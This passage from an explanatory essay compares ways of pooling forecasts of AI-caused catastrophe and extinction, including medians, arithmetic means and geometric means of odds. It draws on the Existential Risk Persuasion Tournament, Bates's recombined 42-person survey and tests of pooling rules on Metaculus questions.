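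A few high forecasts have a large effect on the arithmetic mean. About one in 20 of the non-zero forecasts was above 37%, and those alone add almost two percentage points to the mean, which is more than the median itself. About one in 20 was below one in a million, and the smallest non-zero forecast was one in 100 billion.

The zeros must be left out to get a usable geometric mean of odds, but this removes seven of the least worried people, six of them superforecasters. If each zero were replaced with the smallest non-zero forecast, the geometric mean would fall from about 0.4% to about 0.2%, while the arithmetic mean would fall by only about 4% of its value. The median seems a reasonable summary of the typical answer in a group whose forecasts include both zeros and 92%, though it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are.

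The organisers put a confidence interval around each median by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the forecasts and recalculating the median. For extinction from all causes, the top of the superforecasters' interval was only about twice the bottom. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that such an interval shows how precisely we know the group's median forecast. It does not reflect how unsure each forecaster is. It can be narrow even when forecasts differ by many orders of magnitude, because it depends mainly on how many people answered and how closely their answers cluster near the middle.

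The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, published *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024), both about the tournament's 2023 working paper. *Deep Analysis*, a comparison by the AI model Claude of the working paper and the journal version, lists the main criticisms. The evaluators objected to the choice of aggregation methods, thought the intervals did not properly capture the uncertainty, and wanted estimates of how strongly the forecasts depended on one another. They also asked whether showing participants earlier forecasts had anchored their answers, and whether dropouts had biased the results. According to the comparison, the journal version kept the medians and the bootstrapped intervals.

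The criticism of the intervals seems right if readers take them as the range in which the true risk lies. The criticism about dependence also matters, because the participants had read many of the same arguments. Neither shows that the median is the wrong summary of what the participants said.

### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of extinction by 2100 was 2% for AI-caused extinction and 5% for extinction from any cause. A follow-up survey showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 30 million for AI-caused extinction and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

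The first of these changes is a factor of 600,000, far larger than the 22-fold gap between pooling rules. But the follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which caused the drop. People may have taken the very unlikely examples as a hint, or they may equally have taken the percentages in the first survey as a hint, since most percentages in everyday life are between 1 and 99.

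An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected tournament participants to be less susceptible to it, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter agreed but said an effect a thousand times weaker would still matter. Karger said in the interview that nobody yet knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

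The effect of such a change on the combined estimate would also depend on the pooling rule. Suppose a change of format led a tenth of the forecasters, all already well below the median, to divide their estimates by 1,000. The median would stay the same and the arithmetic mean would hardly move, but the geometric mean of odds would fall by half.

### Choosing forecasters by their reciprocal scores

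We could give more weight to the forecasters most likely to be right. For questions about 2100, the tournament used only the reciprocal score. Hadshar reports separate medians for the top fifth of each group on that score.

| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top-scoring superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
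| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Top-scoring AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

Using only the top scorers lowers the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of more than 12 and the superforecasters' by a factor of more than four. It also brings the two groups' medians much closer together, though one of them is based on only five people.

The case for relying on these people is that reciprocal scores correlate somewhat with accuracy on short-range questions, though it is unclear whether this holds for long-range ones. Superforecasters also scored higher than experts, but this may have little to do with insight into AI. The two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well, and superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing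 forecasts with one another.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. That would have lowered their reciprocal scores whether or not they were right about the risk. People often assume that others think as they do, and in this tournament that assumption lowered scores least for those whose views were near the middle. Selecting forecasters with the best reciprocal scores may therefore remove unusual views without removing mistaken ones.

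### What the first 38 outcomes showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts had performed about equally well overall. In its summary of the results, the institute reports that the gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

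The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. This is good evidence that a group's median forecast is more accurate than a typical member's, at least on short-run questions. The comparison was with individuals, so it doesn't show whether the median is more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean of odds.

There was weak evidence that the median forecast did better than predicting no change, and no evidence that it did better than extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did worse than both of these rules, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

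The table shows how far the participants underestimated AI progress. It lists the probabilities they had given to the actual results on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
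| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we use these results to weight the two groups, the weights depend on which questions we count and whether we treat the outcomes as independent. If we start with equal weights and treat the four outcomes as independent tests, multiplying the probabilities in each column favours the experts by about 65 to 1. This raises the weighted mean of the two extinction medians from 1.7% to 3.0%. But the outcomes are hardly independent, because all four reflect fast progress in language models. Treating them as a single test, using the average probabilities of 24.6% and 9.7%, favours the experts by only 2.5 to 1 and gives a mean of 2.3%. The groups did about equally well across all 38 questions, so counting all of them leaves the weights roughly equal.

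None of these weights is based on a test of the most important belief here, which is whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone can be right that AI will improve quickly and wrong about whether it will kill everyone, or the reverse. The institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant.

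For the arithmetic mean, we can calculate what this implies. Let pᵢ be forecaster i's probability of extinction and wᵢ the weight that their short-run accuracy earns them. Then

weighted mean − ordinary mean = covariance(wᵢ, pᵢ) / mean(wᵢ).

If accuracy has no correlation with risk estimates, weighting forecasters in proportion to their accuracy leaves the mean unchanged. Counting only the few most accurate forecasters could still shift it, but mostly by chance. The short-run record therefore can't settle the dispute between the worried and unworried forecasters. It also doesn't show that their long-run forecasts are equally good, because short-run accuracy may be a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasts for 2100.

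More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. Many of the others may reveal little about who is right about extinction, because the participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators. The institute has since looked for short-run questions on which the two sides differ. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts to find such questions. In 2025 the institute announced a longitudinal panel of experts to forecast AI progress.

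## A 42-person survey recombined by simulation

In 2022 Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, used Carlsmith's chain of premises to argue that people who reason with such chains usually overestimate the risk. Bates based this on a survey of 42 people. Pooling their answers to each premise and multiplying the results gives a risk of 18.7%. When Bates recombined the same answers in a simulation, the main estimate was 1.6%.

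Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, which no longer exists. The fund estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its plans substantially.

### The adapted premises

Carlsmith's chain did not quite fit the fund's question because it stops at 2070 and includes the chance that APS systems never arrive. Bates also thought it did not separate AI that escapes human control from AI that people deliberately misuse, although Carlsmith's fourth premise already requires unintended power-seeking. Bates therefore removed the deadline, told respondents to assume that somebody invents AGI, and added a premise that nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task.

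The respondents came from the blog Astral Codex Ten and two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers take AI risk seriously. Fourteen of the 42 described themselves as experts, some only marginally. The table gives the geometric mean of odds for each premise, converted back to a probability.

| Premise, assuming all earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
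|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it for real tasks | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build at first than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets "high-impact" inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
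| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Directly stated overall probability | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The figures in this table are from the PDF version of the essay, which labels them only as averages. According to a footnote in the forum post version, they are geometric means of odds.

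Removing the added premise and leaving the other answers unchanged would raise the product from 18.7% to 29.9%. The survey and an estimate that includes deliberate misuse therefore cover different events.

Giving the full group the experts' 75.9% for the disempowerment premise raises the group's product from 18.7% to 24.9%, which closes a little more than half of the gap with the experts. Most of the rest comes from the experts' greater confidence that nobody would deliberately cause the catastrophe. Bates attributed almost all the difference between experts and other respondents to the disempowerment premise, which somewhat overstates its effect.

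The essay lists several flaws in the survey. Respondents disagreed about what "alignment" meant. Some assumed that no other catastrophe would destroy humanity first and others did not, which Bates thought made the answers slightly too high on average. Respondents could not enter a range, though some said their real views had two peaks. Seven people expected AGI after 2070 and three in 2070 exactly, but their answers did not differ significantly from the others', so Bates kept their responses.

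Bates also replaced every 0% with 1% and every 100% with 99%, because certainty has no usable odds. Bates reasoned that people who enter 0% or 100% mean "almost certain". Bates left other extreme answers unchanged, so a person who entered 99.9% counted as more certain than one who entered 100%.

### How the simulation works

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations when plausible estimates suggest there should be many. Those estimates usually multiply several factors, such as the share of stars with planets and the chance that life begins on one. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord collected published estimates of each factor, drew one at random for each, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The average number of civilisations could be large even though many draws implied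 an empty galaxy, so seeing no sign of aliens is not so surprising.

Bates applied the same procedure to the survey, building 5,000 artificial forecasters from randomly drawn answers to the six premises. Multiplying each forecaster's six answers together and pooling the results by the geometric mean of odds gives 1.6%.

About 51% of the artificial forecasters had an overall probability below 3%, and about 5% had a probability of 50% or more. Bates considered this spread more important than the 1.6% figure and concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

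Bates explains all the low results by noting that a low draw reduces the product more than a high draw can raise it. The product can never be higher than its lowest factor. Six draws of 60% multiply to about 5%. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a draw of 100% on the last premise can't raise that.

This is true of any one artificial forecaster, but high draws offset low ones in the arithmetic mean across all of them. In the high-low panel, three of the four forecasters had estimates of 9% or below, but the fourth's was high enough to keep their mean at 25%.

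The analogy with aliens is also imperfect. The Fermi calculation produces a number of civilisations, and the spread of results is used to find how likely that number is to be zero. Each draw in Bates's calculation is already a probability of catastrophe, so the spread doesn't show how likely some further event is. Whether a bet should be based on 1.6% or on a much higher average is a separate dispute.

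### Seven figures from one survey

The forum post and Bates's replies to readers there supply enough figures to compare the methods.

| What goes into the pool | Pooling rule | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly stated overall probabilities | Geometric mean of odds | No multiplication | 23.2% |
| Answers to each premise | Geometric mean of odds | Pool-then-multiply | 18.7% |
| Answers to each premise | Arithmetic mean | Pool-then-multiply | 9.74% |
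| Each respondent's own product | Arithmetic mean | Multiply-then-pool | 17.3% |
| Each respondent's own product | Geometric mean of odds | Multiply-then-pool | 2.3% |
| Products of 5,000 artificial forecasters | Arithmetic mean | Recombine, multiply, then pool | 9.65% |
| Products of 5,000 artificial forecasters | Geometric mean of odds | Recombine, multiply, then pool | 1.6% |

The highest figure is more than 14 times the lowest. Without the directly stated probabilities, which are answers to a different question, the highest is still almost 12 times the lowest.

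Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% appears to come from changing the order of pooling and multiplying, although Bates attributes it to accounting for uncertainty about the premises. Multiplying each respondent's own answers and then taking the geometric mean of odds gives 2.3% without any simulation, which is lower than 18.7% by a factor of about eight. Recombining the answers by simulation lowers the estimate by a further factor of 1.4.

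If we use the arithmetic mean throughout, the simulation changes almost nothing, as the recombination identity requires. It gives 9.65%, compared with 9.74% for the product of the premise means. Bates attributed the difference to missing answers, but random variation is enough to explain it. With 5,000 draws spread as widely as these, the simulated mean would typically differ from the exact mean by between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points.

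Using the geometric mean of odds instead of the arithmetic mean lowers the estimate when applied to the final products, but raises it when applied to the premises. For the final products, the result is six to eight times lower. For the premises, it is 18.7% instead of 9.74%, because most premise answers were well above 50%. For example, if the answers to a premise are 50%, 90% and 99%, the arithmetic mean is 80% and the geometric mean of odds is 91%. Multiplying six such premises gives 26% with the arithmetic mean and 55% with the geometric mean of odds.

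Part of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% in Bates's comparison therefore comes from the starting point, because the rule used raises the first number and lowers the second. One reader asked why the table of premises differed so much from the simulated result when both used the same kind of average. Bates replied that the last line of the table was a product of averages instead of an average of products, and called the switch "a tiny bit naughty". The aim was to copy the usual practice and show its effect.

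### Stated probabilities and products

Bates described the answers as internally consistent because the directly stated probabilities pool to 23.2%, close to the 18.7% from the premises. But 18.7% is a product of group averages, so it doesn't show whether each person's stated probability matched the product of the probabilities they gave the premises. A fairer comparison pools those individual products by the same rule as the stated probabilities, which gives 2.3%, about a tenth of the stated figure.

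Some respondents must therefore have stated an overall probability far above the product of their own answers. Bates confirmed in a reply that almost everyone in the survey had put the risk above the headline number of 1.6%, which was calculated entirely from their answers.

Bates attributes the gap to people being bad at multiplying uncertain probabilities in their heads. Someone who gives five high answers and one low one may expect a middling total, but the product has to be lower than the low answer. Under the multiple-stage objection, the gap arises because people set some premises too low, while their stated overall probabilities are sound. Respondents may also have counted routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out.

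The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It differs from Good Judgment's panel, where most forecasters stated roughly the product of the probabilities they gave the premises, so it provides at least some evidence that people who don't simply multiply can reach very different totals. The choice between 2.3% and 23.2% therefore depends on which of the respondents' answers one believes.

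### What recombination loses

Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". The essay's example is a world in which AGI comes from copying a human brain, which might also make alignment easier. Conditional premises can already allow for that kind of correlation between events, but the simulation cannot preserve the correlation between one person's answers.

A reader raised that problem in the comments. If one person gives 10% to all six premises and another gives 99%, they probably have different pictures of AI, and mixing their answers creates simulated forecasters who hold neither picture. Bates called this the strongest argument against using the method for AI risk, but doubted that the survey contained enough correlation to change the conclusion. Bates's correlation matrix showed more positive correlations between the premises than chance would produce,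 and most of them involved the alignment premise.

Bates also reported how many respondents gave answers below 10%, which allows a more direct check. There were 19 such answers. The last column below is a new calculation of how many people we would expect in each row if those 19 answers were spread at random among 42 people answering six questions each.

| Answers below 10% from one person | Respondents | Expected at random |
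|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 26 |
| One | 5 | 13 |
| Two | 2 | 3 |
| Three or four | 3 | 0.3 |

The low answers clearly cluster, since only ten people, or 24% of respondents, gave any. The simulation spreads the same answers out, so at least 37% of artificial forecasters receive one or more. This makes low results more common than among the real respondents. It also makes very high results rarer, because an artificial forecaster must now draw a high answer separately for each of the six premises.

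Another reader proposed comparing the artificial forecasters' products with the real respondents' own, since the two should match if answers to different premises are unrelated. But the arithmetic mean falls by 44%, from 17.3% for the real respondents to 9.65% for the artificial ones, and the geometric mean of odds falls by about 30%, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Some respondents left premises blank, so part of each gap may come from which respondents answered every question.

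Bates replied that correlation might be lowering the result by about 50%, and that this was tolerable when the uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude. That is reasonable for the claim that low results are common, but less reassuring for the 9.65% figure, because multiplying each respondent's own answers together and averaging the products gives nearly twice as much.

The geometric mean of odds responds less to correlation for a mathematical reason. If G stands for the geometric mean, the pooled odds are

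G(p) / G(1 − p),

where p runs over the overall probabilities. With complete answers, G(p) is the same for the real and the artificial forecasters, because recombination rearranges the factors without changing how often each appears. Only G(1 − p) can differ, and it stays close to 1 unless some of the overall probabilities are high. The drop from 2.3% to 1.6% therefore comes from breaking up the respondents who were high on everything. A small drop by this measure is not evidence that people's answers were nearly unrelated.

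### What the extreme answers contribute

A third reader asked how much the result depended on outliers. The forecasting group Samotsvety had recently estimated nuclear risk by discarding the highest and lowest of seven forecasts for each step. The reader thought such trimming made even more sense for an open survey, where some respondents might have given the questions little thought.

Bates reran the simulation without the most extreme answers, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates first mentioned removing only the lowest 10% of answers, but clarified when the reader asked that the rerun had dropped the lowest and highest 10% for each premise, or about four of the 42 answers from each end. Each premise was trimmed separately, so a person could lose their answer to one premise and keep the other five.

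Removing equal numbers of the highest and lowest answers still raises the result, because very low answers affect a product more than very high ones. Changing one premise from 1% to 10% multiplies the product by ten, while changing another from 99% to 90%, an equally large change in odds, lowers it by only 9%. Bates noted that quite a few answers above 99% remained after trimming.

This makes the 1.6% estimate fragile. Removing fewer than one in five answers more than quadrupled it and moved it well outside the range that the Future Fund would have found startling. Bates agreed that this was an important limitation the essay had overlooked. Low-risk results were still more common than high-risk ones, but extremely low results became much rarer.

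Whether the trimmed figure is better depends on why some respondents gave such low answers. After trimming, only the disempowerment premise still had answers that differed by a factor of ten or more. Bates doubted that anyone knows the probabilities of the other five premises that precisely, and pointed out that even a clinical trial of a cancer drug can fail to rule out that the drug has no benefit. That is a good argument against trimming if the low answers express real doubt. But if they come from misread questions or careless entries, keeping them lets a few mistakes heavily influence the result. The reader suggested the check after seeing the results, so there is no special reason to treat the trimmed figure as the correct one either.

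The value used to replace zeros matters less. If Bates had changed one person's 0% on one premise to 0.1% instead of 1%, the geometric mean of odds would have fallen by about 5%, from 1.6% to 1.5%. Several such changes would have a noticeable effect, but raising an answer from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change the result.

### Bates's own checks

Bates had planned two alternative versions in advance. One used only the answers of the 14 self-described experts. The other used the premise probabilities of Carlsmith and his written reviewers, after setting Timelines to 100% and multiplying the odds on every other premise by 1.5, so that a 40% answer becomes 50%. This adjustment raises Carlsmith's own overall probability to 15%. Bates chose it to match the Future Fund's estimate and admitted that it had no methodological justification.

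In both alternative versions, 35% to 40% of the artificial forecasters had estimates below 3%, compared with about half in the full survey. The experts had the highest geometric mean of odds, and the adjusted reviewers fell between the experts and the full survey. So the essay's most quoted conclusion, that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, holds only for the full survey, although all three distributions have the same lopsided shape, as Bates emphasised. Bates preferred the full survey partly because it was closer to the Future Fund's estimate and partly because there was no objective test of who counted as an expert.

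In another check, Bates merged two pairs of premises, which shortened the chain from six premises to four. If disempowerment is almost certain to be a catastrophe, for instance, there is little reason to draw the answers on those two premises from different people. Merging produced fewer extremely low results but barely changed the geometric mean of odds. Bates later cited this as evidence that correlation between some premises did not undermine the conclusion.

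The check is weaker than it appears because merging two premises by multiplying each person's answers keeps all the original factors. G(p) therefore stays the same, and the geometric mean of odds was unlikely to change much. The check also doesn't test for the multiple-stage fallacy, because the respondents had already answered six questions and any bias from the number of questions was already in their answers. Testing for it would require asking new people a shorter chain of questions.

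Bates also ran the simulation on Carlsmith's original figures after randomly shifting each by no more than 1%. The results stayed close to Carlsmith's total, which confirms that the simulation does not create a wide spread where the inputs have none. This test can't help anyone choose a pooling rule, because all the rules give nearly the same result when the answers are nearly identical.

Readers objected that all these versions assume catastrophe requires every step to go wrong. Bates agreed that this structure deserved study, and replied that people who believe in several independent routes to catastrophe should publish a model with probabilities for them. In a follow-up essay based on the same survey, Bates added the possibility that a complete solution to alignment arrives before catastrophe and prevents it. This lowered the risk from 9.8% to 6.7%. Bates used the arithmetic mean of the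 answers for each premise in the follow-up, and noted that, for technical reasons, drawing the answers at random would have made no difference. The starting figure of 9.8% was therefore about six times the first essay's headline number.

### Low-risk worlds or low-risk respondents

Bates describes each artificial forecaster as a possible world, and recommends finding out whether we live in a safe world, with a risk below 3%, or a dangerous one, with a risk above 35%. Bates considers disempowerment the most informative premise to study, because artificial forecasters in the safe and dangerous groups differed sharply on it.

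Some of that difference follows from the definitions. A product of probabilities can exceed 35% only if every factor does, so every answer in a dangerous world must be above 35%. The premises that best separate the two groups will therefore be those to which many respondents gave low answers. This helps identify where people disagree, but it doesn't show that research on disempowerment would reveal more about the actual risk than research on the other premises.

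Treating disagreement between people as a distribution of worlds is also a problem. One reader imagined two respondents who both answer 50%. The first thinks the outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss. The second thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. Only the second divides the possibilities into safe and dangerous worlds, but the survey records 50% for both. Given the same answers, the simulation would have produced the same spread whether all 42 people reasoned like the first respondent or all reasoned like the second.

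Bates defended the distinction with the example of a house whose wiring may be faulty. An owner might hear that the chance of fire is 10% a year, then learn that it is 50% for houses wired by one bad electrician and 1% for all others. Finding out who did the wiring is valuable because the owner should rewire or sell in the first case and can relax in the second. The example works because the owner can check who the electrician was. For AI, the equivalent would be a discoverable fact about how hard these systems are to align or contain. The disagreement among survey respondents is a reason to look for such facts, but it is not a direct estimate of how likely the safe kind of world is.

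The essay partly concedes this, stating that its result reflects what AI-interested members of these online communities believe and will be wrong to the extent that they are systematically wrong.

### The judges' verdict

The Future Fund closed before it could judge the essay, but Open Philanthropy ran a successor contest that accepted work published from September 2022 to May 2023 (EA Forum, *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Bates won one of two third prizes, worth $25,000 each, among 135 submissions (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

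Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries and sometimes liked an essay for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected, so the award does not show that they accepted the 1.6%. The announcement contains no separate assessment of Bates's method. In reply to comments on the announcement, Schukraft wrote that the winning essays had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton", and that a contest for challenges to Open Philanthropy's outlook would naturally reward work more sceptical of AI risk. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it considered the best recent challenge to that outlook.

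## The dispute over averaging probabilities or odds

The pooled risk from Bates's artificial forecasters was 9.65% by the arithmetic mean and 1.6% by the geometric mean of odds. Readers argued at length about which was right, because the Future Fund would have found 1.6% startling and 9.65% fairly ordinary. They were continuing an argument from 2021, when Jaime Sevilla, a researcher on AI forecasting, recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default way to pool forecasts. The philosopher Toby Ord was among those who disagreed.

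### Sevilla's case for odds

Unlike the geometric mean of probabilities, the geometric mean of odds gives consistent answers whether people estimate the chance that something happens or the chance that it doesn't. But the arithmetic mean and the median are also consistent in this way, so this property is not a reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds to either of them.

Sevilla's main theoretical argument relied on a property called external Bayesianity. A pooling rule has this property if, when all the forecasters agree on how strongly new evidence supports the event, pooling their forecasts and then updating gives the same result as updating each forecast and then pooling.

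The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether forecasters update before or after pooling, provided they agree on the strength of the new evidence. The arithmetic mean of probabilities can give different results. Suppose two forecasters give 10% and 50%, which are odds of 1/9 and 1, and agree that the new evidence is three times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it is not. Bayes' rule then multiplies any odds by three. The geometric mean of the original odds is 1/3, which the evidence raises to 1, or 50%. If the forecasters update first, their odds become 1/3 and 3, and the geometric mean is again 1. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 30%, which the evidence raises to 56.25%, but updating first gives 25% and 75%, which average to 50%.

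One critic replied that a rule which treats forecasters equally ought to fail this test. Evidence bears on the forecasters as well as the event, so their weights should change when it arrives. Suppose the evidence has a 60% chance of appearing if the event is going to happen and a 20% chance otherwise. The forecaster who gave the event a 10% chance then expected to see the evidence with probability 24%, and the forecaster who gave it 50% expected to see it with probability 40%. If they started with equal weights, the second should now get 40/64, or 62.5%. The weighted average of their updated forecasts is 0.375 × 25% + 0.625 × 75% = 56.25%, the same result as averaging first and then updating. The arithmetic mean is therefore consistent if we also update the weights. The same reweighting raised the arithmetic mean when Carlsmith's reviewers multiplied before pooling.

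Sevilla also objected that the arithmetic mean depends little on how low a low forecast is. In Sevilla's example, the low forecast came from someone with inside information, which makes the objection seem stronger than it is. If we know who has the inside information, we should give that person more weight whichever averaging method we use.

The difference between a forecast of 0.1% and one of 0.01% matters more for some uses than for others. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) links each pooling rule to a way of scoring forecasts. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%, and the penalty is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Using the forecast of one expert chosen at random has an expected penalty of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. The arithmetic mean, 30%, lowers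 both penalties by 0.04, and no other forecast guarantees a larger improvement. If the penalty is instead the log loss, −ln of the probability given to what actually happened, the geometric mean of odds, 25%, gives the largest guaranteed improvement. Forecasts of 0.01% and 1% get nearly the same Brier score, but the lower one gets a much larger log loss if the event happens.

### Scores on resolved questions

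Sevilla considered the empirical evidence stronger than the theory. It came mainly from a 2014 study of 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions by Satopää and colleagues, in which the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also states that this rule typically beats arithmetic averaging on real data, but cites the same study. An older experiment by David Seaver, in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, found little difference between the rules, but the answers lay between 5% and 95%, where the rules rarely differ much.

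A reader of Sevilla's post then ran a larger test on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Half the questions had at least 78 forecasters. Lower scores are better. The recency-weighted columns give more weight to people who had updated their forecasts recently.

| Pooling rule | Brier, recency-weighted | Log loss, recency-weighted | Brier, unweighted | Log loss, unweighted |
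|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of plain probabilities | 0.114 | 0.368 | 0.128 | 0.409 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean of odds did better than the median and the arithmetic mean on every measure. But weighting forecasts by recency mattered more than the type of average. Weighting improved the Brier score of the geometric mean of odds by 0.014, while switching from the weighted arithmetic mean to the weighted geometric mean of odds improved the score by 0.006.

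The rule using plain probabilities won narrowly because it always lowers the pooled figure, and Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that a question would resolve "yes". The advantage disappeared when Sevilla reversed every question, so that "yes" became "no". It also disappeared with the questions in their original form when Sevilla reran the test on newer data.

Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) compared 21 pooling methods in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*. Only one of their three datasets, which held predictions about whether 25 findings in social and behavioural science would replicate, had enough information to test every method. The other two covered 155 and 304 events from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The arithmetic mean and the median were consistently among the worst methods, which agrees with Sevilla, but averaging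 the log odds was mediocre on most measures in the replication data. The differences between methods were small in all three datasets. Brier scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.15 in the replication data and varied even less in the other two. Hanea and colleagues thought this was hardly enough to justify a strong ranking.

### Pushing the pooled figure away from 50%

Extremizing means pushing a pooled probability further from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. The usual justification is that each forecaster holds part of the evidence, so the group should be more confident than its average member. The extremized geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score in the 2014 study. Sevilla first suggested a power of 2.5.

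On Metaculus, that power raised the recency-weighted log loss from 0.370 to 0.386, a worse score, and barely changed the Brier score. Sevilla tried 1.5 instead, which did better on recent questions. The reader who had run the original test objected that some power will always improve past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated. Metaculus users had also become much less underconfident, with the site's own measure falling from 22% before 2020 to 4% afterwards. A fairer test picks the best power for the previous 100 questions and applies it to later ones. Over about 200 questions, this did only marginally better than the median or the ordinary geometric mean of odds.

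Extremizing, which pushes a combined forecast further from 50%, also complicates the case for averaging odds. The geometric mean of odds tends to be further from 50% than the arithmetic mean of probabilities, so it might score better only because forecasters are too timid. Sevilla tested this by extremizing both, using powers from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.05. At their best settings, the two had identical Brier scores, and the geometric mean of odds did better only on log loss. This suggests that much of its advantage on ordinary questions comes from correcting timid forecasts, and the rest from questions where somebody gave an extreme answer.

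An extremized arithmetic mean performed best overall in Hanea and colleagues' comparison. They had tuned it using the known outcomes, and the plain average was on the right side of 50% more than 84% of the time. They warn that extremizing will do badly where the plain average isn't on the right side.

More general results are mixed. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, for a rule similar to averaging log odds, moving the combined forecast slightly away from 50% is more likely to improve it than worsen it, though it can do either. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) argues that an average should move away from the base rate, which is the event's probability before anyone saw any evidence. Moving away from 50% is therefore right only if the base rate is 50%. Otherwise, the forecast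 might need to move *towards* 50%.

This matters a great deal for rare events. Suppose two forecasters have independent evidence and each gives 1%. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the formula for combining two such forecasts when both start from the same base rate π:

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π,

where o₁ and o₂ are the forecasters' odds. With a base rate of 50%, the answer is 0.01%, because both people have found strong evidence against the event. With a base rate of 0.1%, both have found evidence *for* it, and the answer is about 9%. Nobody knows the base rate for an AI catastrophe. Raising a pooled 1% to a power of 2.5 turns it into 0.001%, and there is no good reason to think that this is even a move in the right direction.

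### When the arithmetic mean is required

Suppose exactly one of several possibilities is true, and we know the probability of catastrophe under each. The law of total probability then gives the overall figure:

P(catastrophe) = P(world 1) × P(catastrophe | world 1) + P(world 2) × P(catastrophe | world 2) + …

This is a weighted arithmetic mean, and no other rule can replace it. A reader of Bates's essay who worked at the FTX Foundation, though not on the prize, illustrated the point with two coins. Coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and we consider the two rates equally likely. We win only if both coins land heads, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%.

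The arithmetic mean is 25%, which is clearly right because A lands heads half the time and, as far as we know, so does B. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. A bet that pays $80 if we win and costs $20 if we lose is worth $5 on average at 25%, so we should take it. At 9% it appears to lose about $11 on average, so we would wrongly refuse it.

The same reader's first example had chances of 1% and 99%, for which both rules give 50%. The rules give different results only when the chances aren't balanced around 50%, and they aren't in most forecasts of AI catastrophe.

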